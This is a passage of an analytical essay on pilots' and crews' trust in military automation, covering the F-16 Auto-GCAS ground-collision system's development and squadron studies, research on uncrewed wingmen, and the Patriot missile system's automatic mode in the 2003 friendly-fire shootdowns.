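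In the same year, the Air Force Research Laboratory had Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, review the programme. Airman Magazine reports that officials had halted it in the 1990s on the basis of a study of accidents caused by disorientation. Mapes found that the study counted accidents but not the flying hours in which they occurred, so it could miss a rising accident rate. For example, if crashes fall from ten to eight while flying falls from 500,000 hours to 300,000, the rate rises from 2 to about 2.7 per 100,000 hours. Once Mapes had the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

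The Defense Safety Oversight Council, which the Pentagon set up to reduce accidents, developed the business case in 2005 and 2006. It found that warning systems had not changed the rate of controlled flight into terrain, and that fighters could meet the accident target only with Auto-GCAS. The council then provided $2.5 million to restart development. Mapes calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft, whereas Skoog's 2009 briefing gave a return of 23 to 1. Neither source explains the difference. The briefing estimated the benefit to the Air Force at 62 lives, 81 aircraft and $3.7 billion.

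A test campaign ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Crews began each type of run with at least four seconds of reaction time, then reduced it to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they reached their comfort limit. By 2009, Skoog had counted seven accidents and five deaths since the project began that the system could have prevented.

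### Why it took so long

Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, blame the delay on distrust, citing "fierce resistance" from pilots. Sue Payton, a former assistant secretary of the Air Force, similarly recalls in Service to America Medals' *Mark Skoog* that pilots didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, points to data storage, which in the 1980s could not support the system on operational aircraft, and adds that the prospect of saving money finally persuaded the Pentagon. FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* makes the same point about money, but NLR lists a FlightGlobal article among its sources, so the two are probably not independent.

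Limited storage may explain the delay in the 1980s, but it is a poor explanation after 1998, when the system worked in flight and mainly needed faster processors. Distrust probably contributed, but Brill and colleagues offer no evidence of how pilots' opinions blocked funding. Squadron pilots do not set the Air Force budget, though former pilots in senior posts have more influence over it. Some of the test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that older pilots, including those in administrative jobs, might be the slowest to trust Auto-GCAS. They contrasted a "fly-by-the-seat-of-your-pants" generation with a younger "Nintendo" one. If they were right, distrust among the people who decided what to buy could have slowed the programme long before most F-16 pilots had a chance to try the system. This remains conjecture, because neither paper included the managers' interviews.

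### A safety system presented as a combat system

Interviewees said that combat systems often had a higher funding priority than safety systems inside the Air Force, and that many people thought of Auto-GCAS as just a safety system. Its advocates therefore told officials and pilots that it would improve both safety and combat capability. This argument is reasonable, because a fighter lost in a training crash is as unavailable for the next war as one shot down by an enemy, and its pilot takes years to replace. Mapes made the same argument, saying that a single technology addressed more than three-quarters of deaths in fighters and also preserved combat capability.

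The advocates also had to contend with a saying about controlled flight into terrain (CFIT): "CFIT weeds out the weak". It reflected a belief that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system. For anyone who holds this belief, each death is evidence that the pilot wasn't good enough, so more deaths do nothing to strengthen the case for Auto-GCAS. The belief also makes wanting the system slightly embarrassing. Mapes attributed the deaths to limits on human reactions and consciousness, a finding that challenged the belief because skilled pilots black out too.

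It is unclear how many people held this belief. An earlier version of the paper by Koltai and colleagues attributes it to some decision-makers, the later version attributes it to some individuals in the Air Force, and neither gives a number. The difference matters because the belief could do more damage among people who controlled funding than among pilots. Nearly every pilot interviewed for the paper mentioned a colleague who had died this way, and it seems unlikely that many of them would have called that colleague weak.

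Presenting a safety system as a combat system could mislead pilots. In the business case, "combat capability" meant aircraft and pilots that would still be available to fight. A pilot who hears the phrase in a briefing could think the system lets him fly lower or more aggressively in a fight, which the designers specifically did not intend. No interviewee reported making this mistake because of the marketing, but the message that helped win the funding was not ideal for teaching pilots how to use the system.

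### What the pilots and engineers thought

The case study asked test pilots and engineers what level of automation each would accept. The scale, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels. At level 1 a person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 10 the computer does everything if it decides that the job should be done, and tells the human only if it sees fit. Level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the person what it did, was the highest that about 65% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers said they would be comfortable with. (The pilots' own paper gives 64%. Neither figure is possible with 15 answers, so some pilots presumably skipped the question.)

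Fighter pilots learn to be self-reliant, so this result surprised the researchers. It is less surprising because level 7 is close to how Auto-GCAS works, and most respondents had helped to test the system. Pilots with the least exposure to it gave the lowest ratings. Experience may have made the others more accepting, or those who disliked the idea may have spent less time on the programme.

Almost half of the engineers (46%) predicted that pilots would choose level 7. This was the most common prediction, but more than half of the engineers who answered predicted something else. Niedober and colleagues take the result as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots, and attribute this to the respect between the two groups. But if the engineers had assumed that pilots thought as they did, about 80% would have predicted level 7. They seem to have expected pilots to differ from them more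 than the pilots did, which fits a team that had spent years designing around pilots' objections.

Eleven pilots marked their initial and latest trust in Auto-GCAS on a graph, with perceived capability along one axis and trust up the other. A diagonal line represented trust in proportion to capability. Most pilots began below the line and moved towards it with experience, ending slightly below. The engineers' marks followed a similar path. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as calibration, but the graph compares pilots' trust with their own opinion of the system, so a pilot who overestimated what it could do and trusted it accordingly would still have placed his mark on the line. The final marks below the line suggest that most pilots withheld some trust even from a system they thought highly capable.

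The pilots called this "healthy skepticism" and said that it was integral to their training. Koltai and colleagues list other possible reasons, including the consequences of trusting too much and a lack of experience with the system, but could not say which mattered most. Engineers described a similar habit. They felt responsible for the test pilots' lives and, because they did not fly themselves, tried to compensate with meticulous data. They said that their first impressions had little effect on their final trust, which depended on tests showing that the system would prevent 98% of collisions. People who take pride in following the evidence might say this even if their first impressions had influenced them. Still, both professions, despite their different training, regarded immediate trust in a new system as unprofessional.

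Some of the engineers placed two marks for the pilots' trust instead of one, the first for before flying with the system and the second for after. One engineer gave separate marks for trust that Auto-GCAS would save the aircraft and trust that it would not interfere with the mission. Lee and See recommend distinguishing between functions in this way, and the two functions correspond to two of the three design requirements. A pilot certain that the system would save him might still switch it off because he expected it to interfere with a bombing run.

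Most pilots strongly agreed with positive statements about the engineers and managers, including that they were competent and that the pilots could have honest conversations with them. The pilots reported that this good opinion had raised their trust before they flew the system. This is compatible with their professional scepticism if their trust would otherwise have started even lower. The graph doesn't show whether this was the case, because it includes no pilots who distrusted the engineers.

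Rumours spread that Auto-GCAS didn't work. Some people pointed to crashes as evidence, although none of the crashed aircraft had carried the system. The researchers suggest several sources of confusion, including the large number of acronyms, different systems with similar names, the long development and possibly rumours spread by opponents. Accidents happened during the three-decade delay, which also gave stories time to accumulate about a system that few pilots had flown.

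Several pilots said Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues. The earlier version of the paper reports that they said they wouldn't need it themselves, while the later version says only that they didn't mention any benefit to their own safety. The later finding is weaker, since a pilot asked about a safety system may naturally talk about the whole force. But it is consistent with the supreme confidence that the researchers observed and that pilots may need in combat. A pilot who supports the system only for his colleagues' sake has little reason of his own to keep it switched on when it becomes inconvenient.

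### The warning chevrons

The chevrons appeared on the pilot's head-up display, a transparent screen in the line of sight. In the 1998 version, they typically appeared five seconds before an automatic recovery and touched as the autopilot took over. Test pilots agreed that the chevrons made the system easier to anticipate but disagreed about whether squadron pilots should have them.

Supporters argued that a pilot who sees the chevrons closing can pull up before the automation has to. Opponents worried that pilots would use them to gauge how close they were to the ground and fly lower or more aggressively. Developmental test pilots, who check whether a system meets its technical requirements, typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots, who assess whether it suits the units that will fight with it, typically wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues do not explain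 the split. Developmental pilots may have been defending the design, which depended on pilots flying as they always had, while operational pilots may have been thinking about squadron pilots who would meet an aggressive automatic manoeuvre for the first time.

The chevrons are also hard to reconcile with the argument against warnings. They appear five seconds before a recovery, well before the 1.5-second limit, and a pilot flying low through mountains would see them constantly. The test pilot in 1998 removed them for the low-level part of the flight to avoid distraction. They are easier to ignore than an alarm and don't take control, so they may not count as a nuisance in the same sense. But a pilot who learns to ignore them loses the benefit their supporters intended.

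Koltai and colleagues suggest that squadron pilots might not need the chevrons because test pilots had already used them to calibrate their trust. This does not follow, because squadron pilots lacked that experience and could benefit from it only through what test pilots told them. If anything, pilots new to the system would seem to need the cue more, at least at first.

Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots flew, or, in the earlier version of the paper, how they themselves flew. Only one is quoted on a change in his own flying, saying that he had flown lower more comfortably. Two of the three had known the system for a long time and had been able to watch other pilots. This is thin evidence of misuse, but it deserves attention because the 98% figure comes from past accidents involving pilots who flew without the system. If pilots fly differently because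 they have it, they may get into situations that those accidents did not include, and the figure would no longer measure how well the system protects them.

### Engineering and organisation

Lyons and colleagues studied the same 15 test pilots and report that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also discuss its reliability, the chevrons and a recovery manoeuvre that resembled what pilots would do themselves. All of these are properties of the machine. They left out the questions about engineers and managers, which made up most of the questionnaire, so their findings don't show whether the machine's properties mattered more to the pilots than working relationships or reputation.

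Comparing different machines within the same service is more informative. F-16 pilots ignored or switched off the earlier warning systems, while the test pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS. The Air Force's values and hierarchy were much the same in both cases, and the main difference between the systems was that the new one rarely interrupted pilots. This is good evidence that engineering matters to trust, although ordinary pilots were reacting to the old systems and test pilots to the new one.

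Attitudes also varied when the system stayed the same. Some pilots had heard that Auto-GCAS failed on aircraft that did not carry it, so they could not have been responding to its performance. Developmental and operational test pilots drew different conclusions from the same chevrons. In these cases the organisation influenced opinion through what people heard and what their jobs required them to worry about.

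The organisation's priorities also influenced the engineering. The 1.5-second limit exists because the team asked pilots what they would tolerate and ranked their answer above preventing crashes. A team that valued accident statistics more than pilots' opinions could have built an equally reliable system that acted three seconds early, but pilots would probably have switched it off. Pilots' trust in the system therefore depended on the team's decision as well as on the engineering.

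The funding history gives the clearest evidence of organisational influence, but that influence was on whether pilots would get the system, not on how far they trusted it. Auto-GCAS was about 95% ready in 1998 but had no funded programme; by 2007 it had one. Computers had improved in the meantime, but the larger changes were an order to halve accidents, a count of crashes that included flying hours, and an argument that linked safety to combat.

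## The F-16 ground-collision system in operational squadrons

Test pilots worked with Auto-GCAS for years before the Air Force brought it into the F-16 fleet in September 2014. By then the development programme had produced several predictions that could be tested in squadrons. Pilots would accept the system if it rarely interrupted them, though they would stay somewhat sceptical. Some might fly differently if they could see the warning chevrons. The engineers expected the system to prevent 98% of collisions with the ground. Pilots might also be ashamed of needing a computer to save them, given the saying that such crashes weed out the weak.

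### The record of saves

The first reported save came within months. Lachance writes that in February 2015 the system received credit for keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria. This was an ideal example for advocates who had presented the safety system as a combat system, because it happened in a war zone.

Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. By May 2020 the company credited it with saving ten pilots and nine F-16s, according to Defence Blog, which reported that more than 600 US F-16s carried the system. The latest count, from 2 December 2026, is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes this count to Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who was announcing a contract worth tens of millions of dollars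 to fit the system to Israel's F-16s. The count therefore also served to promote the system.

If both counts are right, the system saved about 1.6 aircraft a year until May 2020 and fewer than one every two years since. Pilots may be flying the F-16 less or getting into fewer dangerous dives, or Galaor's "at least" figure may come from an old count. Deciding between these explanations would require the number of hours flown, which Colonel Mapes had also found missing from an earlier accident study.

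The count cannot confirm the 98% prediction either, because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. Even a perfect record of 12 out of 12 would prove little, since a system that prevented only 80% of collisions would have about a 7% chance of achieving it. The saves are much better evidence that the system can prevent collisions than that it prevents 98% of them.

In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft. That decision reflects the confidence of the officials who buy the aircraft, which pilots may or may not share.

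### The survey of 142 pilots

In April 2015, seven months after the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory released a large survey of opinions on Auto-GCAS and newer forms of autonomy. Published results, probably from this survey, cover 142 operational fighter pilots who answered online questions about their attitudes to the system and a range of psychological factors. The researchers looked for antecedents of trust, meaning factors that predict how much a person trusts a system, and found some in each of three groups: characteristics of the person, what the person had learned about the system, and the situation.

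These groups closely resemble the three layers in Hoff and Bashir's model, so the survey supports applying the model to fighter pilots. It is less helpful for isolating the organisation's influence. A squadron's briefings and stories would come under what pilots had learned, while its rules and workload would come under the situation, along with influences unrelated to the squadron.

Only about 12% of the pilots, roughly 17 people, said they had experienced an activation. The other 125 could have noticed that the system didn't interrupt them, which Lyons and colleagues had found mattered most to test pilots. But they had to rely on manuals, instructors, videos and other pilots to judge whether it would pull them out of a dive, whereas the test pilots had seen it recover the aircraft repeatedly. Second-hand evidence therefore matters more in an ordinary squadron than it did at Edwards, and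 the organisation supplies most of it.

The 17 activations are also relevant to the nuisance prediction. Lockheed Martin had counted only ten pilots saved across the whole fleet by May 2020, so at least seven of the 17 pilots must have described something the company never counted as a save. Any nuisance activations would be among these seven or more cases, but the group could also include demonstrations and cases in which the system acted a fraction of a second before a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. A few pilots may also have confused Auto-GCAS with another system, as some had done in the earlier case study.

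### Usefulness and use

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) applies the technology acceptance model to Auto-GCAS. Information-systems researchers developed this model to explain why people adopt new software. According to the model, people use a technology if they think it is useful, and are more likely to think so if it is easy to use. The paper tested these relationships with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates several relationships at once and infers each belief from the answers to several questions. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to use. Pilots who found the system easy to use also tended to find it useful, but this relationship was only moderate.

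The weaker result for ease of use makes sense because Auto-GCAS requires no action from the pilot, whereas office software loses much of its value if it is awkward to operate. A pilot's view of how useful Auto-GCAS is probably depends more on whether he believes that he, or someone he flies with, could black out in a hard turn.

This analysis also draws on a survey of 142 operational Air Force pilots, all of whom flew the F-16. The trust survey covered the same system, service and number of respondents, so the two analyses almost certainly use the same data and cover 142 pilots in total, not 284. An unrepresentative sample, such as one with unusually many enthusiasts, would affect both results in the same way, so their agreement is not a replication.

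The direction of the relationship is also uncertain. The model assumes that finding the system useful leads pilots to use it, but pilots who keep it on for months without trouble may come to find it useful. Surveying pilots only once cannot separate these possibilities, however sophisticated the statistics. Surveying the same pilots again a year later would be more likely to separate them.

### Interviews in the squadrons

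The laboratory's four-year field study accompanied the survey. Lachance lists the first bases the researchers would visit, including Hill, Eielson and Shaw in the United States, Aviano in Italy, Kunsan and Osan in South Korea, and several Air National Guard bases. This range improved on the earlier study of 15 test pilots, since squadrons in Utah and South Korea differ in their missions, terrain and commanders.

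*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. The researchers used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has set topics but can follow up on what the pilot says. The topics included how pilots' opinions had formed and changed, how well they understood the system, the cockpit display, the stories they had heard, and whether the system had changed how they flew. As in the test-pilot study, the analysis drew on grounded theory. The team still included Artemio Cacanindin from the flight-test programme, so the researchers were not entirely outsiders.

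They concluded that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, as the test pilots had, and the system's reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, contributed to their trust. This is the main confirmation of what the development team expected, and it is more convincing than the test pilots' approval because squadron pilots had not spent years building the system.

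Pilots also tended to attribute faults to hardware, which Ho and colleagues list among the factors that influenced how trust developed. This may protect trust because a hardware fault belongs to a single aircraft. If a computer fails in one jet out of 20, the maintenance crew replaces it and the pilot has no reason to doubt the other 19. A mistake in how the system predicts a recovery would affect all 20, and nobody in the squadron could repair it. This resembles Lee and See's functional specificity, except that the pilot separates the components from the design rather than one function from another.

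Blaming the hardware can mislead a squadron when the fault lies elsewhere. A squadron that expects faulty parts may replace one, see the problem disappear because the conditions that caused it have not recurred, and conclude that it was right. It would then keep trusting the system despite evidence that should have reduced its trust. Pilots would need to hear what the maintainers and engineers eventually found, not only that the aircraft was flying again.

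Pilots reported that activations did no harm to reputation, which Ho and colleagues had not anticipated. This presumably refers to the reputation of the pilot concerned, given how much fighter pilots value skill and self-reliance. If so, the belief that crashes weed out the weak had less influence in the squadrons than the programme's advocates had feared, or the system had weakened it. A pilot who survives a blackout can explain it to his colleagues, who can see that it might have happened to any of them, whereas if he dies they are left to guess whether he was careless.

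However, pilots were predicting how an activation would affect a colleague's standing or their own, and few of them can have seen a case. In the survey, 12% of pilots reported an activation, which would be three or four people in a squadron of 30. Pilots can easily say that nobody would think less of someone the system had saved. Comparing promotion records or instructors' assessments from before and after an activation would be a stronger test.

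The other surprise was that the cue that helps pilots anticipate a recovery could change how they fly on operations, though this should not have been very surprising after the test pilots' dispute over the chevrons. The finding alone does not settle that dispute, because pilots could respond to the cue by pulling up earlier or by flying lower.

### Stories and videos

Interviewers in the wider field research programme learned that videos of real saves raised pilots' trust. A video shows the ground approaching, the pilot not responding and the aircraft rolling level. Unlike a story told in the squadron bar, its details don't change as it passes from one base to the next. It can also reach hundreds of pilots who have never met the one who was saved.

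The same researchers recommended also showing videos of failures, even if trust fell, because pilots would then learn the system's limits. They worried that seeing only successful recoveries could lead people with little experience of the system to trust it too much. An air force has much less reason to circulate videos of failures than of saves, so following this advice would probably take a deliberate policy.

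Test pilots had said that they trusted a new technology more if a fellow pilot presented it. The effect of videos suggests that seeing what a system does may also matter. The two influences are hard to separate, because a video recorded by an aircraft during a save is also, in a sense, its pilot's testimony.

### Squadron rules

A squadron could require its pilots to leave Auto-GCAS on or let them decide, and it could require them to report every activation. None of the three studies of squadron pilots lists the effect of such rules among its main results. This gap is especially serious for the acceptance analysis, because "use" would reflect obedience rather than choice wherever pilots were ordered to leave the system on. Among those pilots, opinions about usefulness could be related to use only to the extent that some broke the rule or described their habits inaccurately.

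Reporting rules could raise or lower trust. If pilots report every activation, the squadron learns how often the system acts and whether it acted too early. But a commander also learns from the report that the pilot was about to hit the ground, and a pilot who expects an awkward interview may prefer to say nothing. The finding on reputation is encouraging, but it concerns the opinions of colleagues, not of the officers who sign pilots' annual assessments.

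A natural test would arise if a squadron that had let its pilots switch the system off began to require permission. Researchers could compare how often pilots switched it off before and after the change, and survey their trust both times. If switching off became rare while trust stayed the same, the rule would have changed only reliance. If trust rose over the following year, a likely reason would be that the rule had made pilots fly with the system on.

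### Avoiding other aircraft

During their visits, researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots from nine units, four of them outside the continental United States, and 35 F-22 pilots from two units. After answering questions about ground-collision systems, the pilots read descriptions of an automatic air-collision avoidance system and an autonomous wingman, neither of which squadrons had yet. The interviewers then asked what the biggest barrier to trusting each one would be.

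The air-collision system is closely related to Auto-GCAS. It predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and takes control if two are about to collide. Pilots again worried mainly about interference. They need to fly close to other aircraft to practise dogfighting or to inspect a colleague's jet for battle damage, and they didn't want a computer pulling them away. F-22 pilots also feared that the system could put them at a disadvantage in combat. The "do not impede" requirement would therefore apply to this system as much as to Auto-GCAS.

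Some worries were new, and a good record of avoiding the ground did little to answer them. The ground does not move, and a map of it can be checked before take-off, whereas another aircraft can turn without warning. Pilots doubted the data links that aircraft would use to share their positions, and asked what would happen with aircraft that had no link. They also warned that in close formation, an automatic manoeuvre to avoid one aircraft could steer them into another.

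Pilots mentioned their good opinion of Auto-GCAS as a point in favour of further automation. This is only modest evidence that trust carries over from one system to the next, because the interviewers had just asked about ground-collision systems, which would have brought Auto-GCAS to mind. After the interviews, an expert showed some pilots a test video of two aircraft passing at high speed and close range, with the air-collision system working as intended. The researchers observed that these pilots' trust rose almost at once, but did not measure the change.

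### Uncrewed wingmen

The autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself and carry out a human flight leader's instructions, was a more distant prospect. Pilots saw benefits in an aircraft that could carry extra weapons, jam enemy missile batteries and take on targets too dangerous for a person. Their most common concern was that commanding it would add to the work of an already overloaded pilot. They were also concerned about its reliability, its ability to adapt to unforeseen situations, and the absence of a human making decisions in its cockpit.

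Some asked who would be accountable for what an autonomous wingman did. This question doesn't arise in the same way for Auto-GCAS, because it acts only to keep an aircraft from crashing. A flight leader whose autonomous wingman attacks the wrong target could face an inquiry, and might reasonably want to know beforehand whether the service would blame the leader, the manufacturer or no one. Better engineering could make the mistake less likely, but it could not settle who would be blamed.

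The interviews recorded reactions to a description. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots supervised uncrewed wingmen in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four wingmen, watched them for errors, and chose one to strike a ground target. In four scenarios, one of the wingmen was unreliable. The researchers wanted to know whether its mistakes would lower trust in the reliable ones, a phenomenon psychologists call the pull-down effect.

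The researchers found no significant pull-down effect. The pilots seemed to judge each aircraft on its own behaviour, and giving the wingmen different names and apparent capabilities made no detectable difference. With 13 pilots, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said that others needed to replicate the work. The task may also have encouraged pilots to judge the aircraft separately, since their job was to look for errors in each of the four. Unreliable wingmen increased the pilots' mental workload, which supports the concern pilots raised most often in the interviews.

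*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) extends research on the workload problem to crewed fighters. It covers an autopilot that would manoeuvre the pilot's own aircraft in air combat while the pilot did other tasks. The pilot has to divide attention between those tasks and checking that the autopilot is flying safely. The paper explores ways to guide that attention and influence trust while keeping workload low. Auto-GCAS never posed this problem because it acts for a few seconds and then returns control.

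Squadron pilots will also form opinions of uncrewed wingmen they have never flown with. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, one of the Air Force's prototypes for these aircraft, crashed. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the crash to an autopilot newly designed for that prototype. The pilots in the simulator could see which wingman had made the mistake, but a pilot who hears about the crash from a colleague may not learn which autopilot failed, or whether the wingman arriving at his own base uses it. He could end up as misinformed as the pilots who had blamed Auto-GCAS for other aircraft's crashes.

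## The Patriot missile system and the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

Most F-16 pilots had never experienced Auto-GCAS taking over, so they judged it largely by what other people told them. Patriot crews depend on second-hand evidence at least as much, because they can train for years without firing at a real target. A pilot who trusts Auto-GCAS too much endangers himself, but a Patriot crew that makes the same mistake endangers people flying overhead. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew.

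### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence system

The Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Semi-automatic mode suits that job because the computer finds and ranks threats and an operator decides whether to fire. Hawley considers this mode only slightly more automated than Hawk, Patriot's predecessor.

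An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the engagement rules for its automatic mode were adapted from those of Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, and once someone gave permission to start, its computer did nearly everything else. That was reasonable because few friendly objects would have been at that altitude and a missed warhead could have destroyed a city. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft and enemy missiles share the sky and are easier to confuse.

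The adapted mode is also close to all or nothing. Hawley complains that it gives operators very few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

Kahn and colleagues list separate manual and automatic settings for identification, so an operator in semi-automatic mode may authorise a shot at something that only the computer has identified. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station shows the computers' classifications as icons on a screen. The icon for an incoming missile doesn't by itself show the operator whether another classification was nearly as likely.

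### From prohibition to default

Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of operating. This went against the studies' findings, which were that the engagement rules could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance followed the studies, but the Army kept the mode, partly because it was available from Safeguard and partly because a mostly automated defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Because the mode was still there, reversing the policy later required only a new instruction.

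The 1991 Gulf War was the reason for reversing it. Crews switched to automatic to engage Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, and the Army came home, in Hawley's words, "very full of itself" about Patriot. The system's record was less impressive than that confidence suggested. One Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, and The Register (2004) quotes the congressional auditors who found that a software problem had kept the Patriot battery at Dhahran from tracking it. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that the system lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that any crew would run the computer for so long.

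Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode. Nobody died in those incidents, but 28 people died when Patriot failed to stop a missile. An officer looking back at the war could reasonably have concluded that not firing was the greater danger.

In 1992 Hawley was working at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school, and drafted a paper warning about the human side of automation. He says he urged caution on the people developing the system and its training, but did not persuade them. Meanwhile the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. The 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default, but the passage that Kahn and colleagues quote from it concerns ballistic missiles. The speed of these missiles is a good reason to automate engagements with them, but a much weaker one to make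 automatic mode normal when many friendly aircraft are flying.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. Ground crew had checked its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment before the engines started. The equipment later stopped responding, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The navigator checked that the switches were set correctly, and they were, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for an aircraft with broken IFF.

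A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that it was in automatic mode.

As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, rather than just those Iraq was known to have. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and sent an IFF query, but received no reply. They launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

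The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in Mode 1, which is doubtful if its IFF had lost all power.

The British summary does not give the battery's engagement mode. It describes the crew deciding to fire, which fits semi-automatic mode, and Kahn and colleagues report that a person confirmed the engagement in that mode in some of the 2003 incidents. Hawley, however, blames both shootdowns on the Army's decision to switch to automatic mode. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the crew consented to the engagement, so requiring human consent did not protect the Tornado.

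Accounts also differ on how long the crew had. The board says about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. He may have counted only the final decision, while the board counted the whole period in which the crew could have fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But waiting would have looked very dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit their radar.

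### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. They could have put every battery in semi-automatic mode, but that would have slowed the batteries' response to ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, they instead left the batteries in automatic mode and ordered them to hold their launchers on standby. The computer could still track a target and select it for engagement, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

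This rule changed the meaning of a familiar order. The effect of "Bring your launchers to ready" now depended on a setting in another vehicle:

| Battery's mode | While launchers are on standby | After the order to bring them to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No missile can launch | A missile launches only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No missile can launch | A missile launches at a target the system has selected, unless someone stops it |

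In semi-automatic mode the order is a preparatory step, and a cautious officer might give it early to save time, but in automatic mode with a target already selected, it is effectively an order to fire. The rule therefore gave a person the final decision, but that person made it using a control that people associated with preparation.

The rule was also a sign that commanders no longer fully trusted the system, at least to tell friendly aircraft from missiles, but they still relied on it for everything up to launch. A crew member who shared their doubts would have had to remember that the launchers' status was the only remaining safeguard.

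### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White flew an F/A-18 from the carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns. Like every coalition pilot, he was vulnerable to the system, but he had no say in how its crews used it.

On 2 April White was near Karbala, heading back to the ship. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker found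 White's aircraft instead of a ballistic missile.

US Central Command, which ran the war, described the incident differently. According to its summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command post, which accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the fighting, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

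The two accounts call for different remedies. If Central Command was right, people took the second look and made a mistake, so they needed better information or training. If Hawley was right, nobody decided to fire, and the control itself needed changing. The accounts are partly compatible, since someone summarising the event might describe an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. Only Hawley's account explains how the settings interacted. But his own 2007 report, like Central Command's account, describes the F/A-18 as misclassified and does not mention a false track. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

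Central Command's account also shows how agreement between batteries can mislead. The batteries used the same type of radar and similar software, and were looking at the same piece of sky, so whatever misled one could easily have misled the other. In that case, the second report added very little. The officers at the command post seem to have treated it as nearly independent, which would have made it powerful confirmation. For example, if each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 1,000 observations and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same object only once in a million.

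After the shootdowns, some Patriot units used standby routinely (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army later replaced it with Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a target until an operator explicitly consents. Like standby, Weapon Safe gives a person a second look, but the control has only one meaning.

### What training rewarded

In a 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that for 12 years training had concentrated on ballistic missiles. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also said in the briefing that some of the skills officers needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

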